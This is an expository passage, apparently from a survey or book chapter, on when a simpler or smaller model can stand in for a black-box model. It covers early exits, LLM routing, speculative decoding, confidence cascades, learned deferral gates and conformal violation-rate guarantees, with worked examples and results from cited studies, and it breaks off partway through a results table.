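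In one task, a network sorted ten kinds of photograph into two groups of five. When the network's accuracy first matched a linear classifier's, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. A random classifier of the same accuracy would have explained 31%. The network kept the part of its performance that the linear classifier explained, even when training continued until it fitted every training example.

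A trained network therefore tends to stay right on the images that a linear model already classified correctly, and to gain its advantage on others. A hybrid needs this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't provide a region where the linear model could replace the network. No linear classifier is very accurate on this task, and the experiment doesn't identify the images that it gets right. A weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values is also hard to interpret.

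### Images that don't need every layer

A smaller network can also be part of the larger one. A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces a prediction. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, added small classifiers at six earlier points. They could then see how soon each prediction became correct. These are their results for one network, VGG-16, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes:

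| Share of the network's computation used | Images first classified correctly here |
|---|---|
| 15% | 24% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 45% | 14% |
| 60% | 6% |
| 75% | 8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 100% | 4% |
| Never correct | 25% |

Kaya and colleagues report that 95% of images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, don't need the network's full depth. The share is 81% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 69% for Tiny ImageNet.

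Sometimes the extra layers turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the images, and an earlier classifier had been right in well over a third of those cases. Kaya and colleagues say a network is overthinking when it continues past a layer that was already correct. In one example, the first classifier recognised a banana from its overall shape, but the final layer responded to the exposed top of the fruit and predicted ice cream.

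All of these shares depend on having the correct labels, because an image counts as solved early if any of the inner predictions was right, even if later ones switched back and forth between labels. A system in use doesn't have those labels, so Kaya and colleagues also tested a version that stops when a classifier is confident enough. They limited it to half of the original computation and trained the inner classifiers together with the network. On each CIFAR dataset, two of the four networks were at least as accurate as the originals, while the other two lost 0.4 to 3.1 points. On Tiny ImageNet, all four lost accuracy, but with three-quarters of the computation, three of them beat the originals.

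Some of that success came from the joint training, which often makes the whole network more accurate. When Kaya and colleagues left the networks unchanged and only added classifiers, just one of the four networks kept its accuracy with half the computation on the CIFAR datasets.

Early exits look much less promising for recent language models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let a model stop at the first layer whose output was similar enough to the final layer's. This again needs hindsight, since a working system wouldn't have the final output yet. Even when allowed to lose up to five points of accuracy, the six models tested this way skipped only 0% to 7% of their layers. Llama 2, from 2023, skipped 4.7% on a test of general knowledge, and its successor Llama 3 skipped 0.2%. Wei, Du and colleagues suggest that better training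 leaves fewer redundant layers. Models with more than 20 billion parameters seemed better suited to early exits than smaller ones.

These results are not directly comparable with those for images. Wei and colleagues didn't train any inner classifiers, which they acknowledge can help. They also required an early layer to be similar to the final one, so it couldn't count when it was right and the final layer was wrong. One of the models, Qwen2-7B, was 24% accurate on the knowledge test, which is no better than guessing among four options, so its result there is not very informative.

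### Sending queries to a smaller language model

A company can also keep two separate language models and send each query to one of them, which is called routing. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that an earlier router, Hybrid LLM (2024), sent 40% of queries to the smaller of two models. BARTScore, an automatic measure of the quality of generated text, didn't fall when the two were similar Llama 2 models, but it fell by 2.9% when the larger model was GPT-3.5.

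In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with about a million queries. Their small models use at most 20 billion parameters for each token, so a powerful personal computer can run them. The best of these, GPT-OSS-120B, has 120 billion parameters in total but uses only a fraction of them for each token.

| Queries | Handled by the best small model | Standard |
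|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 88.9% | Another language model judged the answer at least as good as a large model's |
| Reasoning questions | 64.9% | Known answer |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 80.4% | Known answer |
| Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | 51.5% | Known answer |

The best small model handled about 71% of queries overall. The chat figure measures what matters for a hybrid, because it compares the small model with a large one, Qwen3-235B. But it depends on the judge, and a language model acting as judge may miss errors that a user would notice.

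The other three rows are stricter than necessary because they count a question against the small model even when both models get it wrong. On the reasoning questions, choosing the best of three large models for each question gave a correct answer only 82.9% of the time. If the small model also failed on all of the remaining 17.1%, it could have replaced the large models on 82% of the questions without adding an error.

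Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a higher headline figure, 88.7%, but they count a query as handled if any of more than 20 small models got it right. Chance alone can produce high figures under this rule. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so 20 models guessing independently would "handle" 88% of it. The effect is smaller for real models because they tend to make the same mistakes. *LLMRank* (2025) has a similar problem. It reports that models with under 20 billion parameters were the best choice for 52.8% of prompts in an older benchmark, but the best choice was again identified in hindsight, and about three-quarters of those prompts are multiple-choice questions.

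By the same standards, the best small model handled 23.2% of queries in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. All three were compared with the same reference answers, so this doesn't show that small models are catching up with the newest large ones.

These findings are useful only if a router can recognise which queries the small model can handle. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of traffic in which four small models could answer 80.7% of queries. A perfect router would have cut energy use by 80%, and one that was right 80% of the time would have cut it by 64%. But the simulation sent every misrouted query to the large model, so routing mistakes only wasted energy. A real router would also send some queries to a small model that answers them incorrectly.

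Tests of real routers are less encouraging. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing methods on the same models and datasets. With 13 leading models, including GPT-5, several recent methods neither beat the single best model nor reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. One of these was the commercial service OpenRouter. In a separate test with 20 small models, 12% of the questions could be answered by at most three of the models. Two of the leading routers got only about a quarter of these questions right, far fewer than a perfect router would. The share of queries a small model can handle is therefore an upper limit that existing routers often fall well short of.

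### Short answers to easy questions

Many language models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but a model of the same size needs less computation if it answers briefly. *Think How to Think* (2025) compares two models with 7 billion parameters, one that answers briefly and one trained to reason at length. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the brief model solved 89.9% of the problems that the long-reasoning model solved. Long reasoning raised accuracy by 5.3% on GSM8K and by 22.4% on a harder set, and it took about four times as much text on both. The gain on GSM8K is smaller than the 10.1% of the long-reasoning model's solved problems that the brief model missed, presumably because the brief model solved some problems that the long-reasoning model got wrong.

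The benefit of thinking at length also depends on the size of the model. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports that on simple reasoning tasks, models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters benefited most. Larger models can more often do without lengthy thinking.

Long reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, much as extra layers did in image networks. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that many studies find accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks, and then falls. In the six models measured in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), between 41% and 74% of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked, and accuracy had fallen 6 to 13 points by the end.

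Most of this extra reasoning was harmless on some tasks. On a set of mathematics problems, 79% of it came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell by 17 points. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, because the peak is known only in hindsight and a model that switches between options may pass through the right one by luck. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) finds that adding wrong options to a multiple-choice question makes models reason longer, almost in proportion to the number of options. It also gives examples of the opposite failure, in which models that answer without reasoning get harder questions wrong.

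### A small model drafts and a large one checks

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts some text and a large model checks every token, so there is no need to decide in advance when the small model is good enough. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) proved in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* that every possible text is exactly as likely under this method as if the large model had written alone.

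Write $p(x)$ for the large model's probability of token $x$ and $q(x)$ for the small model's. The method works as follows:

1. The small model drafts several tokens, one after another.
2. The large model calculates its own probabilities for all of these positions at once.
3. Starting from the first token, the algorithm accepts each one with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token, with probabilities proportional to $\max(0,\, p(x) - q(x))$. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model.

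Suppose the text so far is "The loan was" and the vocabulary has only three words:

| Next word | Large model, $p$ | Small model, $q$ | Chance of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 0.50 | 0.70 | 71% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| refused | 0.30 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| delayed | 0.20 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

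The small model proposes "approved" too often, so the algorithm rejects that word in 20% of all cases. It then substitutes "refused" a quarter of the time and "delayed" three-quarters of the time. These replacements add exactly the probability that the small model's proposals lacked for those two words, so the last column matches the large model's probabilities.

The same argument works for any vocabulary. The chance of drafting and accepting $x$ is $q(x) \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \min(p(x), q(x))$. Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate,

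$$\beta = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x)),$$

which is 0.80 in the example. A rejection therefore has probability $1 - \beta$. The gaps $\max(0,\, p(x) - q(x))$ also add up to $1 - \beta$, so the chance of rejecting the draft and then drawing $x$ is exactly the gap for $x$. The total is

$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0,\, p(x) - q(x)) = p(x).$$

A poor draft model makes the method slower but can't change the distribution. *Meet the Future Halfway* (2026) uses the same acceptance rule and notes that this guarantee holds in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors on real hardware could therefore still change the distribution.

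The acceptance rate measures how often the small model sufficed. Leviathan and colleagues measured it for small transformers and for bigram models, which predict from counts using only the latest token:

| Large model and task | Bigram model | Small transformers |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, translation | 0.19–0.20 | 0.62–0.82 |
| T5-XXL, summarising news | 0.16–0.23 | 0.53–0.74 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | not tested | 0.57–0.75 |
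| Model with 97 million parameters, general text | 0.05 | 0.88–0.89 |

The smallest draft model for T5-XXL had less than a hundredth of its parameters, yet the algorithm accepted over half of its tokens.

The acceptance rate equals one minus the variational distance, so Nguyen's results can be converted to acceptance rates. The fixed n-gram rule had an average distance from the transformer of 0.47 on TinyStories and 0.60 on Wikipedia, so as a draft model it would have acceptance rates of about 0.53 and 0.40. This is the fairest available comparison between the two kinds of substitute, and the readable one does worse, even though Nguyen's texts and transformers were simple.

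Speculative decoding still needs the large model to evaluate every token. It saves time because a large model can often check several tokens about as quickly as it can generate one. With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and drafts of five tokens, generation is up to 3.7 times as fast but takes 1.6 times as much arithmetic. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) notes that the acceptance rate depends on the text so far, and reports consistent disparities in users' speed-ups.

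Like Nguyen's figures, acceptance rates measure fidelity. The algorithm may reject "big" because the large model gives "large" a higher probability, even when both words are equally suitable, and it is likely to accept a mistake that both models make. We also can't compare a rate per token with the share of whole queries that a small model can answer. If the algorithm accepted each token independently with probability 0.8, it would accept all of a 20-token answer only about 1% of the time, but the small model on its own might have given an equally good answer in different words.

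## Deciding input by input whether the simple model will do

Unlike speculative decoding, most hybrids have to choose a model without the black box's answer, so they need some other sign that the simple model will do.

### The ideal rule

Write $a_s(x)$ for the chance that the simple model is right on input $x$, and $a_c(x)$ for the black box's chance. Let $v$ be the value placed on simplicity, meaning the accuracy that a user would give up to have the simple model handle an input. The user might want a readable reason or a lower running cost. If an error costs 1, using the simple model has an expected cost of $1 - a_s(x)$, and deferring has an expected cost of $1 - a_c(x) + v$. The simple model is at least as good a choice when

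$$a_s(x) \geq a_c(x) - v.$$

The choice for one input doesn't affect any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input also minimizes the average loss. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove this for any two fixed models. They also show that a wrong choice raises the expected loss by exactly the amount by which the inequality fails. If $v$ is 2 points, a bank should use the simple model for an applicant when that model is 89% likely to be right and the black box is 90% likely to be right. If the simple model's chance were 85%, using it would raise the bank's expected loss by 3 points.

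Deferring to the black box affects accuracy only on inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that among 100 similar applicants, both models are right on 70 and both are wrong on 15. Only the black box is right on another 10, and only the simple model is right on the remaining 5. Deferring all 100 to the black box corrects 10 errors and introduces 5, which raises accuracy by 5 percentage points.

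A bank might prefer to cap the share of applicants it defers instead of setting $v$. If the gate can take any form, each cap corresponds to some value of $v$, under mild assumptions. This correspondence fails when the gate has to be a decision tree. Schwartz and colleagues construct a dataset of seven points where one of the best available trade-offs isn't optimal for any $v$.

Nobody knows $a_s(x)$ and $a_c(x)$ for a particular input, so every practical gate uses a substitute. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, compare gates by what has to run before they can choose:

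| Gate | What must run first |
|---|---|
| Coverage by a rule | The rule's conditions |
| Agreement between the models | Both models |
| The simple model's confidence | The simple model |
| Distance from the simple model's decision boundary | The simple model |
| A separate gate that uses only the input | The gate itself |

### Rules as their own gate

Deciding coverage for a whole rule or leaf at once means applying the ideal decision rule to an average over its inputs. In the trees of Schwartz and colleagues, a leaf keeps its inputs if its error rate is no higher than the black box's plus the deferral penalty. That is the right choice for every input in the leaf only if they are all alike.

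Suppose a leaf holds 1,000 applicants and $v$ is 3 points. For 900 of them, the leaf's label is right 94% of the time and the black box 93%. For the other 100, the figures are 60% and 90%. Over the whole leaf they are 90.6% and 92.7%, a gap smaller than $v$, so the leaf keeps everyone, although deferring the 100 to the black box would avoid 30 errors. One more split could separate them, but an ordinary tree algorithm doesn't search for such groups, because it doesn't compare the tree's errors with the black box's.

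This matters less when the black box is equally accurate everywhere, which is the condition for Schwartz and colleagues' limit of 12.5 points. Deferring an input then always has the same expected cost $q$, including the penalty. A tree with error rate $R$ can defer nothing or everything, so its cost is at most the smaller of $R$ and $q$. If no tree has an error rate below $R$ without deferring, even the best possible tree costs at least $2qR$ with deferral, because each leaf predicts its more common label and so errs on at most half its inputs. The difference in cost between the two trees is therefore at most $R(1 - 2R)$, with the maximum at $q = R$. That is 12.5 points if $R$ is 25%, but only 4.5 points if $R$ is 5%. If the black box's accuracy is uneven, the bound grows by the excess errors the black box makes in its worse regions, and can become useless.

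On images, another model must run before the rules can be applied. Schwartz and colleagues tested photographs of 200 bird species, using a neural network to detect 112 concepts that people can understand. A tree then either identified the species from those concepts or deferred to another network that worked from the pixels. The hybrid matched the accuracy of a standard concept-based model while the tree handled 57% of the photographs. Because the comparison was with the concept-based model, it doesn't show that the hybrid is as accurate as the black box alone. The tree's reasons are also only as reliable as the concept detector, whose workings people can't interpret.

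### Agreement with the black box

An agreement gate runs both models and uses the simple model's answer when the two agree and the black box's when they differ. The hybrid's labels are therefore always the same as the black box's, so accuracy can't fall. But the gate saves no computation, and the simple model can never correct the black box's mistakes.

The same problem arises with numeric predictions. Suppose the black box predicts 10, the simple model predicts 14 and the truth is 15. A gate that requires the predictions to be within 1 of each other would defer to the black box, even though the simple model's error is 1 and the black box's is 5. Uddin and colleagues instead measure degradation as the simple model's error minus the black box's, which gives $1 - 5 = -4$, an improvement. Their measure requires labelled data, but checking agreement does not.

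### Where confidence misleads

A cascade runs the simple model first and runs the complex model only when the simple model's confidence is below a threshold. Confidence is usually the highest probability that the simple model gives to any class. Paul Viola and Michael Jones made cascades well known in 2001 with a face detector. Its early stages needed little computation and rejected most patches of an image, so the later stages ran only on patches that might contain a face.

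Confidence is an estimate of $a_s(x)$ and gives no direct information about $a_c(x)$. Consider two groups of 1,000 inputs each, with a simple model whose confidence is exactly right:

| Group | Simple model is right | Black box is right | Errors avoided by deferring the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Predictable labels | 95% | 99.9% | 49 |

Any confidence threshold between 60% and 95% routes both groups to the wrong model. The noisy inputs go to the black box, which does no better on them, and the predictable ones stay with the simple model, which is 4.9 points less accurate on them. A lower threshold sends no inputs to the black box, and a higher one sends all of them. Better calibration can't help, since the confidence figures are already correct.

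### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues give a condition under which confidence works as well as the ideal rule for deferring to the black box. The inputs must fall in the same order whether ranked by the simple model's chance of being right or by that chance minus the black box's. This can hold even when the black box is more accurate on some inputs than on others. If the simple model is right 95%, 80% and 60% of the time on three kinds of input, and the black box 97%, 90% and 80%, the black box's advantage is 2, 10 and 20 points. The inputs on which the simple model is least confident are then also the ones that gain most from deferral.

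The condition always holds if the black box's accuracy is constant. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) assumes this by treating the large model's error as a single rate. If the small model is perfectly calibrated, the best threshold is then the large model's accuracy minus the cost of using it. For the two groups above, the black box's average accuracy is about 80%, so with no added cost the threshold would be 80%, which would make the wrong choice for both groups.

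In experiments with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Jitkrittum and colleagues found that the first network's confidence was often good enough for deciding when to use the second. When they trained both networks on every class, also using the second network's confidence helped very little. They then made the second network a dog specialist by training it on all the dog photographs but only 2% or 4% of the others. The confidence gate now did clearly worse, because it sent difficult photographs of other things to a network trained mostly on dogs.

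Label noise and distribution shift caused similar problems. In one test, 10 or 25 of the 100 classes had random labels on their training images, and the confidence gate wasted deferrals on images that neither network could classify. In another, some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, while the test set had equal numbers of each. The larger network was more accurate on the rare classes, but the smaller network's confidence didn't indicate which images the larger one would classify better.

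### Distance from the decision boundary

*Interpret When Possible* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combines a decision tree with a black box. Inputs near the tree's decision boundary go to the black box, and the rest go to the tree. Users can change the coverage by moving the threshold, without retraining either model. Wang and Lin's linear hybrid, an earlier version of the idea, sends inputs with scores in a middle band to the black box.

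Li and colleagues call their tree compact, but Heile and colleagues describe trees of this kind as complex, with 100 to 1,000 leaves. A person could follow one path through such a tree but would struggle to understand the whole tree.

Using distance from the tree's decision boundary as the gate works if the tree's mistakes lie near that boundary. Suppose a tree approves everyone who earns over $40,000, but applicants with new businesses often default whatever they earn. An applicant with a new business and an income of $90,000 is far from the boundary, so the gate sends the case to the tree even if the black box has learned that such applicants often default. A path through the tree also doesn't fully explain a decision, because the separate gate determines whether the tree is used.

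### Training a gate for the purpose

*Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced the approach now called learning to defer. It trains the decision to defer on the output of the whole system, including the person or model that takes over. Earlier work on classifiers that could decline to answer had considered only the classifier itself.

Jitkrittum and colleagues train such a gate for two existing models. On held-out examples, they run both models and assign each example a target of 1 if only the black box is right, −1 if only the simple model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average target among similar inputs is $a_c - a_s$, the quantity in the ideal rule. A small neural network then learns to predict the target from the simple model's class probabilities, so the gate can decide without running the black box.

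This can work because the simple model's probabilities contain more than a confidence level. If the model divides its probability among several breeds of dog, the photograph probably shows a dog and the specialist is worth consulting, but the specialist probably won't help if the probability is divided among a chair, a bridge and a violin. Learned gates did better than confidence in the tests with a specialist, noisy labels and distribution shift. They improve little on confidence if the simple model's output doesn't help predict when the black box will be wrong.

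A learned gate can also overfit. When the dog specialist had also been trained on 8% of the other photographs, its advantage was harder to predict, and a gate with only two small hidden layers fitted its training examples but failed on new ones. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reports a newer training method that consistently beat both confidence and an older learned gate. Confidence and the older gate both did extremely badly in one test with a specialist model. The method with targets of 1, 0 and −1 failed in another test, possibly because it overfitted.

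Other results are less favourable to learned gates. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), two learned methods first deferred images that the classifier had got wrong, but their choices quickly got worse after about 15% of images for one method and 40% for the other. One of them seemed to have learned a shortcut for deferral. The alternatives had problems too, since the uncertainty estimates from Bayesian neural networks were so small that the results were very sensitive to the threshold.

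A gate can also use the input alone, so neither model has to run first. Uddin and colleagues do this with logistic regression and set the threshold on separate calibration data. Training the gate still requires running both models on labelled examples. Ignoring the simple model's output makes sense when that model needs a lot of compute, as a small language model does, but a short rule list needs almost none, and its output is useful to the gate. Gates for language models tend to learn which model is best overall instead of which will answer a particular hard query, according to *The Routing Plateau* (2026).

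### Hard inputs where the black box is still overkill

The ideal rule can favour the simple model on inputs that are hard for both, such as the applicants whose repayment was close to a coin toss. A model from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows how this happens. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $d$, and sets the chance of a correct answer to $\sigma(\theta - d)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The gain from deferral is then

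$$\sigma(\theta_c - d) - \sigma(\theta_s - d),$$

which is largest when the difficulty is halfway between the two abilities. With $\theta_s = 0$ and $\theta_c = 2$:

| Difficulty | Simple model is right | Black box is right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 points |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10.1 points |

The easiest and hardest inputs here gain equally from deferral. A confidence gate would defer the hardest first.

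Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, found that an expensive language model helped more on moderately hard queries than on the hardest ones. They ranked 800 queries by the share of 26 models that failed them, then sent one-fifth of the queries to the expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. Sending the expensive model the queries between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave an overall accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending it the hardest fifth. Because only one-fifth of the queries went to the expensive model, its advantage over the cheap one must have been about 30 points larger in the moderately hard group. Part of this gap follows from how difficulty was defined, since the expensive model can't have an advantage on a query that all 26 models fail.

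Wang and colleagues think routers should send the hardest queries to the stronger model, and they object to evaluations that score routers higher for doing otherwise. That would make sense if right answers to hard queries were worth more, but then it would be more direct to weight errors on those queries more heavily and keep the ideal rule.

Using the simple model wherever both models fail keeps costs down, but users may assume its answer is reliable. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a small and a large model chose the same wrong answer to a question about which biome has cold winters and pine forests. It recommends telling users when no available model is confident. *ECVL-ROUTER* (2025) describes a router trained to send the small model every query that both models fail. Its failure rate was below 20% under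 lenient quality standards and 88.7% under the strictest. A system for consequential decisions therefore needs a third option, such as declining to answer or asking a person, for inputs that neither model handles well.

### What measures of difficulty can say about replacement

Prediction depth is the layer at which a neural network reaches its final answer for an input. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) calculates it by comparing an image's representation, at the input and after each layer, with those of the training images. Each comparison predicts the most common class among the 30 nearest training images. The depth is the earliest layer at which this prediction matches the network's final answer and continues to match at every later layer. If the prediction is "ship" at the input, "aeroplane" after layer 1 and "bird" from layer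 2 onwards, and the network's final answer is "bird", the depth is 2.

Networks trained on different samples of the data tend to agree about images with low depth, and they are more often right about them. But networks can also settle early on an answer that is consistently wrong, such as "aeroplane" for a bird photographed against a blue sky. Baldock and colleagues identify such images by comparing an image's depth when it is in the training set with its depth when it is left out. Images with a high depth when included and a low depth when left out "look like a different class", and the networks nearly always misclassify them.

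Low depth shows that a vote based on early layers would reproduce the network's output, but not that the output is correct or that a readable model could produce it. Measuring depth requires running the whole network, so using it to choose between models saves no computation. In one group of 100 images, a vote after layer 4 was 98% accurate, compared with 25% for the full network. But finding those images depended on knowing their depth in training, which requires their labels.

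Pointwise usable information measures how much an input helps a given type of model to predict its label. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one model, $g'$, with the inputs and another, $g$, on the labels alone, with an empty input $\varnothing$. For an input $x$ with label $y$, the measure is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y).$$

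Suppose two labels are equally common, so the model without inputs gives each a probability of 50%. If the model that sees the input gives the example's label 90%, the input supplies $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. If it gives that label only 20%, the score is −1.32 bits, so the input made the prediction worse. A wrong label can cause this. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one of the lowest scores belonged to "Cynthia chewed.", which is labeled ungrammatical.

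A low score for one type of model doesn't show whether another would do better. For that, one would calculate the measure for both the simple model and the black box. If both learn the same label frequencies without inputs, the difference between their scores is

$$\log_2 \frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_s(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_c$ and $p_s$ are the probabilities that the black box and the simple model give to the true label. The difference is zero on noisy inputs where both models give the same probabilities, however hard those inputs are. Averaged over a region, it can also reveal a loss that accuracy misses, such as when a rule treats borrowers with a 4% and a 20% risk of default alike. But it requires the true label, so it can help find a region in past data but can't decide which model should handle a new input.

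The measure can also help identify where a very simple model might be enough. In a dataset of hate speech and other offensive posts, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the text gave BERT, a language model, an average of 0.724 bits of information about the label. When they removed every word except 50 potentially offensive ones, 0.490 bits remained. Checking posts against a word list might therefore achieve much of BERT's performance on this dataset, but both methods could miss hateful posts that contain none of those words.

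## What it takes to guarantee that the replacement is safe

No gate routes every input correctly, so a guarantee can only limit how often the simple model does worse than the black box would have. Uddin and colleagues give such a guarantee for gates that use only the input.

### What counts as safe

Uddin and colleagues measure degradation against the true value $y$, where $h_s$ is the simple model and $h_c$ the black box:

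$$d(x, y) = |y - h_s(x)| - |y - h_c(x)|$$

An input is safe if its degradation is at most a tolerance $\tau$. The violation rate is the share of unsafe inputs among those the gate sends to the simple model. The user sets a cap $\alpha$ on this rate and an acceptable chance $\delta$ of missing the cap, and the guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{violation rate} > \alpha) \leq \delta.$$

The probability is over random draws of the calibration set. With $\alpha = 20\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$, at least nine in ten calibration sets should lead to a violation rate of 20% or less.

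Fidelity to the black box is a different standard, because it ignores the true value. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, adapt the definition to answers that are right or wrong, and count an input as unsafe only if the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one is right. For yes-or-no predictions, that gives four cases:

| | Black box right | Black box wrong |
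|---|---|---|
| Simple model right | Safe, models agree | Safe, models disagree |
| Simple model wrong | Violation, models disagree | Safe, models agree |

Violations are only some of the disagreements between the two models. In the loan example from the first section, if the two misjudge entirely different applicants in the region, the violation rate is 4% even though the models are equally accurate. Capping violations is stricter than requiring equal accuracy because a violation isn't offset when the simple model corrects a black-box error elsewhere.

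When answers are either right or wrong, the hybrid's accuracy can fall by at most the coverage times the violation rate. With 60% coverage and a 5% violation rate, it falls by at most 3 points. Some papers allow much higher violation rates. Uddin and Bauer divided questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, between a cheap language model and GPT-4, and capped the violation rate at 20%. The cheap model handled 90% of the questions and stayed within the cap, at 19.1%, but on about 17 of every 100 questions the system gave a wrong answer where GPT-4 would have been right.

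For numeric predictions, the cap limits how many violations occur, not how large they are. A prediction just outside the tolerance counts the same as one far outside it.

The cap is also a share of the inputs routed to the simple model, so the number of people harmed grows with coverage. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, used a similar guarantee to silence false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care, limiting the share of silenced alarms that were real. In their main experiments, the system silenced 2.4% of all real alarms with a 5% cap. Raising the cap to 10% silenced far more alarms, including 16% of the real ones.

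### Setting the threshold

The method of Uddin and colleagues has four steps:

1. Split the data into training, validation, calibration and test sets, and train both models.
2. Run both models on labelled examples and mark each example safe or unsafe.
3. Train the gate, a logistic regression that scores how likely an input is to be safe.
4. On the calibration set, find the lowest score threshold at which an upper bound on the violation rate is no higher than the cap. Inputs that score at or above it go to the simple model. If no threshold qualifies, the black box handles everything.

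Step 4 uses an upper bound because the observed rate may be low by luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest violation rate that would still have a chance of $\delta$ of producing so few violations. If there are none among $n$ routed cases, the bound $u$ solves $(1 - u)^n = \delta$, so

$$u = 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

With 300 routed cases and $\delta = 10\%$, this gives $1 - 0.1^{1/300} = 0.76\%$. We can be 90% confident that the true violation rate is no higher than that. Fewer cases or more violations raise the bound quickly:

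| Violations seen | 50 routed cases | 100 routed cases | 300 routed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 17.8% | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 15.0% | 5.1% |

Only calibration cases above the threshold count towards $n$. Certifying a 5% cap takes at least 45 of these cases with no violations, and certifying a 1% cap takes at least 230. A bank that wants to be sure of losing no more than one point of overall accuracy at 60% coverage needs a cap of about 1.7%, which it could certify with 8 violations in 800 routed cases.

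The gate's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the bound depends only on the counts of safe and unsafe cases above the threshold. When Uddin and colleagues corrected the scores so that they matched observed frequencies much better, coverage stayed the same or fell by a few points. If the gate ranks inputs badly, the guarantee still holds, but the gate can send only a few inputs to the simple model.

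The bound assumes that calibration cases are independent. Syed and Yasaei point out that their data don't quite meet this assumption, because the 5,037 alarms come from 2,260 recordings. Ten alarms from one patient carry less information than ten from different patients, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### When no threshold can meet the cap

Whether a gate can meet a cap depends on how many inputs are safe to begin with. Let $\pi$ be that share. At a given threshold, let $T$ be the fraction of safe inputs that the gate sends to the simple model and $F$ the fraction of unsafe ones. The violation rate is then

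$$V = \frac{(1-\pi)F}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Setting $V \leq \alpha$ and collecting the terms in $F$ gives $(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)F \leq \pi\alpha T$, or

$$\frac{T}{F} \geq \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\alpha}.$$

If 16% of inputs are safe and the cap is 20%, the gate must be at least $(0.84 \times 0.8)/(0.16 \times 0.2) = 21$ times as likely to accept a safe input as an unsafe one. Out of 1,000 inputs, 160 are safe and 840 are unsafe, so a gate that accepted 40 safe inputs could accept at most 10 unsafe ones. In the experiment with these figures, Uddin and colleagues' gate fell far short of that ratio and correctly routed no inputs.

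If 82% of inputs are safe, the required ratio is only 0.88. Sending every input to the simple model, without any gate, would give a ratio of 1 and a violation rate of 18%. Anyone considering this method can estimate $\pi$ from a few hundred labelled examples before training a gate.

### Results on 35 datasets

The main experiments used 35 datasets, each containing 2,000 combinations of hyperparameters, such as learning rate and batch size, for training a neural network on one task. The models had to predict how accurate the resulting network would be. The black box was a random forest of 1,500 trees, and the simple model was a decision tree of up to 15 levels, which may be too large for anyone to read.

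These are the results with a 20% cap and $\delta = 10\%$. The required ratios and the numbers of datasets are calculated from other figures in the paper. A negative tolerance means the simple model had to be better than the black box by that amount.

| Tolerance | Safe inputs | Ratio required | Datasets with any routing | Average coverage | Violation rate where routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 16% | 21 | 0 | 0% | none routed |
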